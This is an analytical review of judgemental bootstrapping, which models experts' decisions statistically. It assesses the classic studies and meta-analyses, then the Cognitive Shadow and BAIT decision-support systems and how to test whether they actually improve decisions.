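Colin Camerer concluded in 1981, in words that Armstrong quotes, that models should improve judgement under "almost any realistic task conditions". This holds only if C is small enough, and the limit depends on the task. Suppose that G is 0.7 and R_s is 0.8. If the cues predict the outcome well (R_e = 0.8), the model outperforms the expert as long as C is below 0.31. If they predict it poorly (R_e = 0.4), the limit falls to 0.10, so the expert needs only a little extra knowledge to outperform the model.

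### Clinicians against their models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the inequality on 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test results whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He regressed each clinician's ratings on the test's 11 scales, then compared the ratings and the model's predictions with the patients' diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions had a correlation of 0.31.

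The equation shows why the gain was so small. On average, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. Removing noise added 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.07, but the models lost nearly 0.05 because a weighted sum left out something the clinicians knew.

The gain was small, but the model was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of the 29 pairs. When Goldberg fitted the models to 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, about 79 per cent of the models were still more accurate than their clinicians. When he fitted them to 86 patients, 72 per cent were.

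Goldberg reported that a result like 25 out of 29 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand. But he treated the 29 comparisons as independent, although all the clinicians rated the same patients. If a weighted sum happened to suit those patients, it would have helped most of the models. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the average difference ranged from a gain of 0.10 at one to a loss of 0.07 at another. Goldberg marked three of these samples as uncontaminated, which in this kind of research usually means that the people making the diagnoses did not rely on the test scores. Averaged over the 300 patients in those three samples, the models did slightly worse than the clinicians, by about 0.02.

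Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model of a single clinician, and a model of the averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so modelling the averages could remove little more, and it still lost the clinicians' extra knowledge. An organisation with several experts may therefore do better to average their judgements than to model one of them. But every expert then has to judge every case, so Goldberg suggested a model of the average as a substitute that requires less work from the experts.

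### Other tests against outcomes

Armstrong describes another early comparison, which Dawes reported in 1971. The admissions committee for the psychology PhD at the University of Oregon had sorted applicants into six categories, from immediate rejection to a fellowship offer. The model, a weighted sum of cues such as test scores and grades, correlated 0.78 with the committee's decisions on 384 applicants. The committee admitted none of the applicants the model placed in the bottom 55 per cent, so the model could have screened them out without changing who got in.

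The evidence that the model was also more accurate is much weaker, because it comes from only 19 students who had been in the programme for a year. Armstrong puts the model's correlation with their performance at roughly twice the committee's, while *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* lists the gain as 0.06. With so few students, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the committee, which had admitted only people it rated highly. Its ratings of the 19 therefore varied little and were unlikely to correlate strongly with performance. The range of the model's predictions was less restricted because the committee had not selected on them directly.

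Armstrong's review covers eleven comparisons. By his reckoning the models were more accurate in eight and less accurate in one, and two were ties. Goldberg's clinicians and the Oregon committee account for two of the eight gains, and a study of bankruptcy for another. The other eight comparisons were these:

| Judges and task | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 people judging the "worth" of coloured ellipses | Average correlation with true worth 0.84 for people, 0.89 for models |
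| 98 psychology students forecasting the grades of 110 graduate students | All 98 models beat their judges |
| 3 interviewers rating job applicants | Models much better than two interviewers, level with the third |
| 13 managers forecasting a magazine's advertising pages | Models' errors 6.4% smaller on average |
| 5 analysts forecasting returns on securities | Models better in 72% of comparisons |
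| 16 managers predicting the success of insurance agents | Negligible gain |
| 28 bank officers predicting loan defaults | Level |
| 116 interviewers rating Israeli conscripts | Correlation with later disciplinary record 0.230 for interviewers, 0.216 for models |

The ellipse experiment shows that removing noise from people's judgements can be enough for a model to outperform them. The experimenters set the true worth of each ellipse by a rule that was not a weighted sum, and people practised for 11 days with the right answers provided. A weighted sum fitted to their judgements was still more accurate than they were.

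The eight-to-one count in favour of the models is weaker evidence than it looks. In five of the eleven comparisons, the researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to fit them. The interviewers' predictions correlated only about 0.06 with later job performance, so a model could do much better than they did and still be of little use. The one study that favoured the judges was also the largest, with 26,197 conscripts.

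How an analyst prepares the cues can also reverse a result. In the bankruptcy study, loan officers judged 60 large corporations, and Robert Libby concluded that the officers were more accurate than their models. Some of the financial cues had a few extreme values, which can distort a weighted sum. When Goldberg transformed those cues and repeated the analysis, the share of officers who were less accurate than their models rose from 23 to 72 per cent.

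All these comparisons use correlations or similar measures of error, which treat mistakes of the same size alike, whatever they cost. Armstrong also describes studies in which managers decided how much to produce and how many people to employ, and the researchers compared costs. In a simulated version with 86 managers, none did better than the model of his own decisions. This is useful evidence for routine, repeated decisions where overreacting to one month's figures is expensive.

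A model that is only as accurate as the expert can still be worth using, because experts' time costs money. In one of Armstrong's examples, twelve physicians each read the files of 200 applicants for hospital internships and then met for two days. The reading and meetings took about 64 working days in all. A clerk could have entered the data for a model in less than a day.

### Why the gain is smaller for experts

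Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper covers 259 task environments from 78 papers. The judges' achievement averaged 0.55, and the equation gave an average of 0.64 for models of the same judges. Their 2008 article covers 249 environments from 86 papers, so its averages may differ somewhat.

The average gain of 0.09 conceals a large difference between novices and experts. The table puts their average statistics for each group into the equation:

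| | Novices (200 environments) | Experts (27 environments) |
|---|---|---|
| G, match between the weighted sums | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| R_e, predictability of the outcome | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| R_s, linear fit of the judge | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| C, knowledge beyond the weighted sum | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Gain from removing noise | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Loss of extra knowledge | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Net gain from these averages | 0.13 | 0.02 |
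| Average gain reported | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The last two rows differ slightly because multiplying averages is not the same as averaging products. Both show that replacing experts with their models gained almost nothing on average. The experts' judgements fitted a weighted sum a little better than the novices' did, so there was less noise to remove, and the experts had much more valid knowledge that a weighted sum leaves out.

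Part of the contrast comes from how researchers ran the studies. Many laboratory papers did not report C, and in those cases Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, which they considered reasonable given how experimenters had generated the data. With C at zero, a model of any judge with some valid knowledge must do at least as well as the judge, because the equation then gives the judge no accuracy that the model lacks. Novices also mostly worked on different tasks from experts, so the table does not show what would happen if both groups judged the same cases.

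Karelaia and Hogarth then looked at when models gained most. The gain was larger when the outcome was more predictable and the judges were less consistent, as the equation implies. It was also larger when the judges had less expertise and no chance to learn the task, when the cues overlapped little, and when researchers gave the judges the cue values instead of having them work the values out. A judge who has to find and read the cues herself, like a doctor examining a patient, may notice things that are missing from the analyst's data.

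*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task, on the grounds that people seldom get such feedback at work. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the models' average gain over the judges was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. According to the text, the models did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, but in the paper's list of gains, rounded to two decimal places, 35 are positive, six are zero and 11 are negative. The two largest gains by far, 0.73 and 0.67, come from a single study with eight students. Leaving out that study's four tasks would lower the overall average to about 0.06.

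Only one study in the collection, on weather forecasting, compared experts and novices directly. It had two experts and two novices, and replacing their judgements with those of the models brought no improvement in any of its four tasks.

A much larger estimate comes from a 2013 analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. Errors of measurement lower correlations, so they estimated what each statistic would have been without such errors. This raised the average gain from 0.07 to 0.23. However, they obtained 0.23 by subtracting the judges' uncorrected achievement from the models' corrected accuracy. They also report corrected figures for the judges, which allow a fairer comparison:

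| Field | Models, corrected | Judges, uncorrected | Judges, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Business | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Education | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Psychology | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Other | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| All | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

With both sides of the comparison corrected, the overall gain is 0.17, and in business the models do slightly worse than the judges. Even 0.17 is probably too high, because Kaufmann and colleagues corrected G for the judges' unreliability. G compares the predictions of two equations, and fitting those equations already removes most of the judges' random error. In medicine, the gain was only 0.01 before correction, so nearly all of the models' apparent advantage there comes from the corrections.

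Most of the gains in these meta-analyses are products of G and R_e, which researchers calculated from the equation without trying the models on new cases. Karelaia and Hogarth say that only new cases can really test a model's validity. Testing on the fitted cases overstates accuracy less here than when an analyst predicts the judge's ratings, because chance variation in those ratings is usually unrelated to the outcome. But if the judge has extra knowledge, a model with many cues and few cases can pick up some of it by chance in the fitted cases but not in new ones. Fitting a model to few cases also makes its weights less accurate. At the hospital where Goldberg's clinicians did best, the average gain was 0.05 when he fitted and tested the models on all 200 patients, but 0.01 when he fitted them to 33 and tested them on the other 167.

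### Smoothing a person's own estimates

Hardy and colleagues found a gain from judgemental bootstrapping in an experiment much larger than most earlier ones. They asked 1,440 members of the public in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere. They then fitted a smooth curve to each set of twelve estimates and replaced the estimates with the values on the curve.

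Participants who worked alone were off by 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit on average, and the curves reduced this error by 0.75 degrees. Other participants could first look up the temperatures of an American city of their choice. Their average error was 12.7 degrees, and the curves reduced it by 0.63 degrees. The reduction was about 5 per cent in both groups and, with so many participants, was very unlikely to be due to chance.

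The curves helped because neighbouring months have similar temperatures. If someone puts June at 80 degrees, July at 70 and August at 82, the July figure is probably a slip, and a smooth curve raises it. Hardy and colleagues got similar results simply by averaging estimates from neighbouring months. So the experiment shows that people's estimates contain erratic errors, which even a crude method can partly remove.

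It provides much less evidence about replacing an expert. Each curve used only the month as a cue, so the curves did not capture how anyone weighs several pieces of evidence. They also replaced the estimates they were fitted to and made no predictions for new cities. A climatologist whose twelve estimates already lay on a smooth curve would gain nothing from the procedure. Someone who forgot that July is winter in Sydney would still get a curve with the seasons reversed.

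The gain was largest for cities in the southern hemisphere, and there was no clear gain for American cities, which participants presumably knew best. This fits the meta-analyses, which found smaller gains for experts, although the comparison here is between cities rather than between people with different amounts of expertise.

### Equal weights and models trained on outcomes

Beating the expert is a low standard for a model if a simpler one can also do it. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes called linear models "improper" if their weights were chosen by a non-optimal method. The weights may come from intuition or from a model of a judge, or they may all be equal. He presented evidence that even these models predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. He and Bernard Corrigan had earlier reanalysed the studies of the ellipses, the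 clinicians, the graduate students' grades and the Oregon admissions. According to Armstrong, equal weights did better than the models of the judges.

An example shows why. Suppose that three uncorrelated cues, each with the same spread, should have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The table gives the resulting G for three sets of weights:

| Weights | G |
|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 0.93 |
| Judge A's model: 3, 1, 2 | 0.93 |
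| Judge B's model: 1, 3, 2 | 0.79 |

Equal weights predict the outcome as well as the model of Judge A, who identified the most important cue but mixed up the other two. They do better than the model of Judge B, who gave the most important cue the least weight. If the cues were positively correlated, the three sets of predictions would be more alike, so the choice of weights would matter even less.

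Experts are still needed to choose the cues and say whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Equal weights predict poorly when the list includes many useless cues. If only one of five uncorrelated cues matters, equal weights give a G of 0.45, and a model of an expert who knew which cue to use would do far better. But in studies with a short list of good cues, a model's success does not show that capturing the expert's weights helped. An analyst should therefore include an equally weighted sum in every comparison.

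Where outcomes are available, the analyst can also fit the weights to them. A formula that Goldberg had developed from outcomes correlated 0.44 with the patients' diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a clinician and 0.39 for the most accurate clinician. Even this formula did not require precise weights, since it adds three of the test's scales and subtracts two others. In the study of advertising pages, a model fitted to actual sales also beat the models of the managers.

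Fitting a model to outcomes doesn't always take many cases. If the 11 scales predict diagnoses about as well as they did in Goldberg's data, a rough calculation suggests that predictions from a regression fitted to the diagnoses of 100 patients would correlate about 0.37 with the diagnoses of new patients, which is better than the typical model of a clinician does.

Showing that a model of one expert beats that expert takes many patients with known diagnoses. For a clinician and model typical of Goldberg's pairs, the standard error of the model's gain over the clinician is about 0.64/√n, where n is the number of such patients. Distinguishing a gain of 0.03 from zero would take about 1,800 patients, and a gain of 0.07 about 340. An analyst with enough outcomes to show that the captured model is better than the expert usually has enough to build a better model without the expert's judgements.

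Goldberg meant the method for situations where outcomes are missing or unreliable. He argued that if models beat judges where researchers can check the outcomes, it is reasonable to assume that they also do where nobody can. This assumption is the weakest step in the case for replacement, because experts who never find out how their cases ended have had little chance to learn which cues matter, so they may weight the cues less well than the experts in the studies did.

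Outcome records can be incomplete. A bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, and a university has grades only for students it admitted. A model fitted to those records may be wrong about the applicants they turned away. A captured policy avoids this gap if the expert judged every applicant, but her judgements of the rejected applicants remain unchecked.

### Shared errors and missing facts

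Removing noise leaves an expert's systematic errors in place, because the model keeps the same G. In one study that Armstrong describes, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. A patient's suspiciousness correlated 0.49 with the psychiatrists' predictions and −0.03 with actual assaults. A model of those psychiatrists would consistently mark suspicious patients as dangerous.

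Basing the model on several experts removes their individual quirks but keeps any misconception they share, as Cronbach and Gleser pointed out in 1965 in a passage Goldberg quotes.

Removing an expert's inconsistency makes predictions worse if the expert's weights point the wrong way overall, so that G is negative. Armstrong gives a similar example from academic publishing, where experiments have found that reviewers are biased against surprising results. A model of these reviewers would apply the bias to every paper, so an author with a surprising result would have a better chance with inconsistent reviewers.

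An expert may also know a decisive fact that the model has no cue for. Paul Meehl called such facts "broken leg" cues. In Armstrong's illustration, a racing model rates a horse highly on its record even though the horse has a broken leg. Armstrong adds that no researcher has found this to be a serious problem. But such cases are rare by definition, so a study of average accuracy would hardly detect the problem.

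Suppose a model makes the right decision for 900 of 1,000 ordinary patients and a doctor for 870. Another five patients have a dangerous allergy that is not among the cues. The doctor treats all five correctly and the model gets all five wrong. The model still makes more correct decisions overall, 900 to the doctor's 875. But it makes five more dangerous mistakes and only 30 fewer ordinary ones, so the doctor is the better choice if a dangerous mistake is more than six times as bad as an ordinary one.

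When an expert can name such a fact in advance, the analyst can add it as a cue or have the system refer those patients to a doctor. For facts that nobody anticipated, someone has to be able to overrule the model, but people often do so for poor reasons. An exploratory analysis by Hardy and colleagues suggests when overruling helps. Participants who had consulted an American city's temperatures could adjust them for the city they were judging. For other American cities, these adjustments generally made the figures less accurate, even among the tenth of participants who knew most about the weather. For cities in the southern hemisphere, the best-informed tenth greatly improved the figures, presumably because they knew that the seasons are reversed. An expert who can point to a specific fact missing from the model therefore has a better case for overruling it than one who only feels that its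 answer is slightly off.

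## Running a captured model beside the expert in real time

An organisation can also leave every decision with the expert and use the captured model to check it. In *Cognitive shadow*, Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury (2013) proposed such a system for people who judge whether ships are threats. Their software predicts the expert's decision from the same situation and warns when the actual decision differs, since the expert may have departed from his usual way of judging. Thales has since developed the idea into the Cognitive Shadow software that researchers used in the pilot studies described earlier.

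### From recorded decisions to a warning

The system first needs a table of past cases. Whenever the operator makes a decision, the software stores it with the cue values at that moment, such as a ship's speed and whether its radio transponder is on. If a ship switches off its transponder ten seconds after the operator calls it friendly, and the software instead stores the later state, the model may learn that this operator considers ships with their transponders off to be friendly.

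The software then trains several algorithms on the table, because nobody knows in advance which kind, such as a weighted sum or a tree, will suit a particular operator. Cross-validation estimates how well each would predict new decisions. The system can keep the best algorithm or combine several by a vote. Voting is safer when a few perform about equally well, since the top score may be due to chance, but it helps little if they all fail on the same ships.

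When the next ship appears, the model predicts the operator's classification from its cues. In *shadowing mode*, the software waits for the operator to decide and shows a warning only if the decision differs from the prediction. In *recommendation mode*, it shows the prediction first. The software then adds the new decision to the table and retrains the models so that they can follow changes in the operator's policy.

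The software can also show which factors led to a prediction. For a decision tree, it can display the branches that the case followed, for example "transponder off, speed above 20 knots: suspect". For a model that nobody can read directly, it can change one cue at a time and report how the prediction changes. An operator who sees that a warning depends on the transponder, and knows the crew has reported it broken, can dismiss the warning in seconds. The explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, which may not match the operator's own reasoning.

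### How often a warning would be right

Suppose an operator decides whether each of 1,000 drones is a threat. She slips in 5 per cent of cases, giving an answer she would reject on a second look. The model predicts her intended answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not she slips.

The expert makes 50 slips. The model predicts her intended answer in 45 of them, which produces a warning, and matches her mistaken answer in the other five. It also mispredicts 95 of the 950 decisions she makes as intended, and each of these produces a false alarm. She therefore sees 140 warnings, of which 45, or 32 per cent, correctly flag slips.

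If s is the slip rate and a is the model's accuracy, the share of warnings that are right is

s × a / [s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)]

The table gives average numbers for 1,000 decisions:

| Slip rate | Model's accuracy | Slips caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 45 of 50 | 95 | 32% |
| 5% | 95% | 47.5 of 50 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 5% | 99% | 49.5 of 50 | 9.5 | 84% |
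| 1% | 90% | 9 of 10 | 99 | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 9.9 of 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

A warning is more likely to be right than wrong only if the expert slips more often than the model mispredicts her. Careful experts are therefore the hardest to help with these warnings. If an expert slips 1 per cent of the time, even a model that is 99 per cent accurate gives as many false alarms as useful warnings.

The same model also seems much less reliable in shadowing mode than in recommendation mode. In recommendation mode, the operator would see 1,000 predictions, of which 900 match what she intends. In shadowing mode, she would see only the 140 mismatches, and two-thirds of those warnings would be false. She could reasonably trust the model when it makes recommendations and start ignoring it when it shadows her.

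If she accepted every warning, she would always end up with the model's answer, and her accuracy would fall from 95 to 90 per cent. The system helps only if she can tell correct warnings from false ones. If she changed her answer after 80 per cent of the correct warnings and 10 per cent of the false ones, she would fix 36 slips and make nine or ten new mistakes, leaving her with about 976 decisions as intended instead of 950.

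Two of the assumptions are generous. People often slip on difficult cases, where the model may also be less accurate. If it predicted the intended answer for only 60 per cent of the slips, it would catch 30 of them, and 24 per cent of its warnings would be right. The analyst also cannot measure the 90 per cent directly, because the records show what the operator did, not what she intended. In this example the model would match 860 of her recorded decisions, made up of the 855 it predicted correctly and the five slips where it made the same error, so a measured agreement of 86 per cent would correspond to a true accuracy of 90 per cent.

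All of this measures the operator against her own intentions, not against whether the drones were really dangerous.

### What a mismatch can mean

When the operator and the model disagree, she may have made a slip, the model may have mispredicted an ordinary case, or the situation may be new and she may have read it correctly. In all three cases, the software detects only that her decision differs from the model's prediction.

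If the operator slipped, she should change her decision. If the model was wrong, she should keep her decision, and the software should add the case to its training data. A new situation may need more than that, because the training data may not include the fact that made it unusual. For example, a fishing boat might head straight for a warship at high speed just after the operator hears on the radio that a crew member is badly hurt. Retraining without a cue for the radio message could teach the model that she considers fast, approaching boats friendly.

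The software can flag some new situations by measuring how far a case is from the cases it learned from. This would catch a ship travelling faster than any in the table, but not the fishing boat, because all its recorded cues are familiar. The software could include a short text box for the operator to explain why she is rejecting a warning. If she has time to fill it in, the analyst would have some chance of finding the missing cue.

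### Whose policy to use, and when to warn

Designers have to decide whose decisions to model. Lafond and colleagues proposed modelling the user, and expected users to trust the model because it comes from their own judgements. A model of experienced colleagues is more useful for a trainee, but an established expert would keep getting warnings about cases she deliberately judges differently from them.

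The next decision is when the model should start giving advice. Participants in the 2025 weather-avoidance study by Ramon Alaman and colleagues judged 150 cases before the system gave any. Whether 150 is enough depends partly on how rare the important decisions are. If an operator calls 4 per cent of ships suspect, 150 cases give the model only about six examples of that judgement.

A silent live test, like those described for hospital patients, is a safer guide, but a short one can mislead. If the model correctly predicts 45 of 50 decisions, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 78 to 97 per cent. Software that switches itself on as soon as its running score reaches 90 per cent will often do so after a lucky streak, so designers should fix the trial's length in advance.

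They also have to choose how high the model's confidence must be to trigger a warning. Many algorithms give a probability with each prediction, and the formula above converts this into the chance that the operator has slipped. With a slip rate of 5 per cent, the model's confidence must be 95 per cent for a warning to have an even chance of being right. A lower threshold makes sense if missing a slip is much worse than raising a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, a warning is worthwhile once the chance of a slip exceeds one in eleven, which requires only about 66 per cent confidence. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 90 per cent of the predictions made with 90 per cent confidence match.

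### Learning from decisions the system has influenced

Retraining on live decisions creates a problem, because the model has influenced some of them. Suppose that for a certain type of ship, an operator's first answer is "suspect" 60 per cent of the time and "uncertain" the rest, depending on something the software does not record. The model always predicts "suspect", so the software warns her whenever she answers "uncertain", and she changes her answer to "suspect" after half of those warnings. Her final answers are then 80 per cent "suspect". A model retrained on them will predict "suspect" with more confidence, although her own judgement has not changed.

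In shadowing mode, the software can store the operator's first answer separately from her final one, as it did in the weather-avoidance study. Training on first answers prevents most of the feedback from the model's predictions into its training data. First answers still include slips, but random slips mainly make the model less precise, while answers influenced by the model pull it towards its own earlier predictions. Recommendation mode does not allow this separation, because the operator sees the prediction before she answers.

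A designer who wants recommendation mode could withhold advice on a random tenth of cases and retrain the model on those. In the drone example, doing the same in shadowing mode would let through four or five slips that the system would otherwise have caught in every 1,000 decisions. Where that is too dangerous, the operator could judge old cases again later without advice.

Even then, earlier warnings may have changed how she judges. Comparing her with colleagues who work without the system might reveal this.

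### Models that predict their own reliability

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to the Cognitive Shadow called metacognition. A second model, or *meta-model*, learns from the situations in which the first model has predicted well or badly, and estimates how reliable the first model will be in the current situation. The operator can use this estimate to decide whether to rely on the system.

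In the drone example, suppose the model's 90 per cent accuracy is an average of 99 per cent on 500 drones in open country and 81 per cent on 500 near an airport, and the operator makes 25 slips in each group. If the system warns only about drones in open country, it catches about 25 slips and raises about five false alarms, so 84 per cent of the warnings are right. But it misses the half of the slips that occur near the airport, where the operator may most need help.

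A meta-model also needs errors to learn from. If the first model is 90 per cent accurate on 150 held-out predictions, it has made only 15 errors, which are very few for finding a pattern. The meta-model also cannot learn about kinds of situation that have not occurred yet. And since its training data record whether the first model matched the operator, an operator's slip counts as an error by the first model.

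So far, the published experiment by Schulze and colleagues gives only baseline data. Thirty-five people, most of them students, classified simulated ships without any advice. After a training round, they completed three 12-minute scenarios with 30 ships each. Every ship had seven features, such as whether its identification signal was on, and the display marked suspicious features in red. Participants had to classify a ship as friendly if it had at most two red features, uncertain if it had three or four, and suspect if it had five or more. The features changed twice during each scenario.

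Average accuracy was 81 per cent. In the three main scenarios, participants recognised only 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect ships, but when they called a ship suspect, they were right at least 93 per cent of the time. Most mistakes were one step too lenient, such as calling a suspect ship uncertain. The researchers plan to add recommendations in the next phase and a confidence value for each recommendation in the phase after that.

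A decision aid could improve on these results considerably, but a captured model may not be the best one for this task. If a participant usually classifies ships with five red features as uncertain, a model of her decisions will predict the same mistake, whereas a program that counted the red features would get every ship right. The later phases can therefore test how people use advice and confidence values, but they will provide little evidence about the situations policy capturing is meant for, where nobody can write down the expert's rule.

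In this task, with 30 ships and two changes, a participant might make 90 classifications in 12 minutes. If 14 per cent of them produced a warning, as in the drone example, she would see about one warning a minute. Lafond and colleagues wanted the system to be minimally intrusive so that it would not add to the operator's mental load, but warnings at that rate might well add to it.

### Prototypes at sea and in the cockpit

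Lafond, Labonté and colleagues called the software a prototype in *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (2020), and Ramon Alaman and colleagues still did in 2025. The cockpit studies used simulated flights or cases on a screen, and the maritime work by Schulze and colleagues also used simulation.

The company's marketing suggests a more developed system. Thales' *Turning data overload into information superiority in Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)* describes two experienced radar operators facing an approaching swarm of boats. Their screens flash red because one of them has wrongly classified a friendly ship as hostile. They correct the mistake and repel the attack. The story illustrates what the product might do, but it is not evidence that any navy has the system in service. It also leaves out false alarms, which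 would be most distracting during an attack.

### A hospital system that reports what colleagues would do

Dutch researchers have built a different kind of system for hospitals, which models a panel of doctors rather than the individual user. *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) first applied it to necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys the intestines of very premature babies. Some of these babies will die without surgery, but many die during or after the operation, or survive with serious disabilities. The doctors have to recommend either surgery or comfort care.

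Two surgeons and two neonatologists (specialists in newborn babies) chose 14 factors, including birth weight, brain scan results and the parents' wishes. The researchers combined these into 35 invented patients, leaving out implausible combinations, and 15 specialists said whether they would recommend surgery for each. A logistic regression on the 525 answers estimated the weight of each factor. For a new patient, the doctor enters the factors and sees an estimate of the percentage of the panel that would recommend surgery, such as 18 per cent. Green and red shading shows which factors raised or lowered the figure.

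The weights show how much one factor matters. Suppose the figure is 18 per cent for a baby whose parents prefer comfort care. If the parents wanted surgery instead, the odds would be 8.6 times as high and the figure would rise to 65 per cent.

A doctor could easily misread such a percentage. The regression gives every specialist the same weights, so "18 per cent" may mean that about one specialist in six would always operate, or that every specialist would operate about one time in six. If some specialists would always operate, the doctor might want to hear from them. Showing each specialist some cases more than once would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

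The model's predictions differed from the panel's percentages by 4.5 points on average. The difference would probably be larger for new patients, because the regression fitted 22 coefficients to only 35 different patients, and the researchers measured the difference on those same patients.

*Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis* extended the experiment to the whole of the Netherlands. In *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025) then compared two versions of the model with real decisions at the hospital in Groningen. One version was built from the judgements of 17 specialists at the hospital, and the other from those of 62 across the country. On the records of 40 babies, half of whom had received surgery, the local version matched 85 per cent of the decisions and the national version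 80 per cent.

To get these figures, the researchers turned the predicted percentages into recommendations, using cut-offs chosen to fit the same 40 babies. The national version's cut-off was 89 per cent, so a prediction that 88 per cent of specialists would recommend surgery counted as a recommendation for comfort care. The equal split between treatments was also artificial, because 71 babies in the original group received surgery and 20 received comfort care. In that group, always predicting surgery would have matched 78 per cent of decisions, only slightly fewer than the national version matched.

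In one mismatch, the case fell outside what the model covered. The parents of a baby weighing less than 500 grams wanted surgery, and the national version of the model put support for it at 94 per cent. The doctors chose comfort care because of the very low weight, a severe infection that antibiotics had not controlled, and a shortage of platelets that transfusions had not corrected. The lowest weight in the original experiment was 500 grams, and the model had no separate factor for either the infection or the platelet shortage. Nobody can show that the doctors were right, but they had clear reasons that the model could not take into account.

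The newest hospital version concerns adults in intensive care. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, asked 36 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals to choose whether to continue life support, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it for each of 25 invented patients. Doctors had said beforehand that the expected length of stay would matter, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. The researchers put the model of these choices into a web-based system that shows what share of the doctors would make each choice.

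Doctors still training in intensive care gave frailty significantly more weight than the specialists did, so a panel with more trainees could give different percentages for the same frail patient. Thoral and colleagues also warn that the system may reinforce majority opinion, although they think that showing a percentage instead of a recommendation reduces the risk. It may reduce the risk less when the percentage is extreme, because a doctor who learns that only 9 per cent of colleagues would continue treatment may find it hard to treat the figure as neutral.

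Hospital use of the system lags behind its development. Thoral and colleagues report no trial with real patients, and Verhoeven and colleagues were still planning to test the national version on new cases in several Dutch centres. Councyl, which works with three of the system's original developers, sells the technology more widely. Diemel reports in *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do* that the company has had about ten paying customers, and mentions mortgage and benefits providers as possible users.

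According to Diemel, the software keeps learning from experts' choices while in use, so it is open to the same feedback as the Cognitive Shadow. If doctors move towards the majority after seeing the percentages, and the software learns from their final choices, the majority will appear to grow. Earlier, ten Broeke and colleagues had warned that a panel's misjudgements could carry over into later decisions in this way. They suggested choosing the panel carefully, making it large enough that one person's mistake has little effect, and having doctors from different specialties judge the cases in pairs.

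Diemel also describes how a power station could let the system replace a valve without an expert checking the decision, if at least nine in ten experts would agree. Such a rule might suit routine maintenance, where a mistake wastes one valve. It would still need to be checked against the valves' actual condition, because nine in ten experts can agree to replace a sound valve.

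## Testing whether the support improves decisions

An operator who changes her answer after a warning may make it better or worse. The software's records contain only her decisions and the model's predictions, so they don't show which happened. Researchers need an experiment in which they know the right answers and some people work without the model.

### What a fair test needs

The unaided group matters because people get better at most judgement tasks just by practising. Karelaia and Hogarth collected learning experiments in which people judged about 100 cases on average. They tracked the product G × R_s, which is high when a judge's weights match those the task requires and the judge applies them consistently. In ten task environments where people received no feedback, this product rose by an average of 0.28 from a starting level of 0.49. If those people had been using a decision aid,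 anyone comparing their early and late judgements would have credited the aid with the whole improvement.

Researchers should randomly assign people to aided and unaided groups, and give both groups the same cases over the same period. Schulze and colleagues plan to compare later participants, who will receive advice, with 35 people already tested without it. Those 35 people's average scores ranged from 77 to 85 per cent across three scenarios with identical rules, so scores in this task can easily change by several points for reasons unrelated to advice. The researchers also excluded four people with unusually low scores, who might have gained the most from help. The comparison would be more reliable if they tested a new unaided group in each phase and kept the low scorers in.

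The baseline scores had a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. With that much variation, a trial would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of three points, and about 40 in each group for a gain of five.

The right answers have to come from a source other than the participants' opinions. The test cases should be new to both the participants and the model, since people may remember cases they have already discussed with the software. Researchers should also keep measuring performance after they remove the aid. If the group that had the aid then does worse than people who never had it, the group has come to depend on it. If the two groups do equally well, the aid corrected mistakes without teaching anything. If the aided group stays ahead, its members have learned something.

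### Why agreement with the model is not enough

Suppose an operator and her model each classify 100 aircraft as hostile or friendly, and each is right about 80 of them:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 70 | 10 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an operator and a model disagree about 20 of 100 aircraft. If she accepts the model's answer for all 20, their agreement rises from 80 to 100 per cent, but she fixes ten mistakes and makes ten new ones, so her accuracy stays at 80 per cent. If she accepts the model's answer in eight of the ten cases where it is right and two of the ten where it is wrong, agreement rises only to 90 per cent, but her accuracy rises to 86 per cent.

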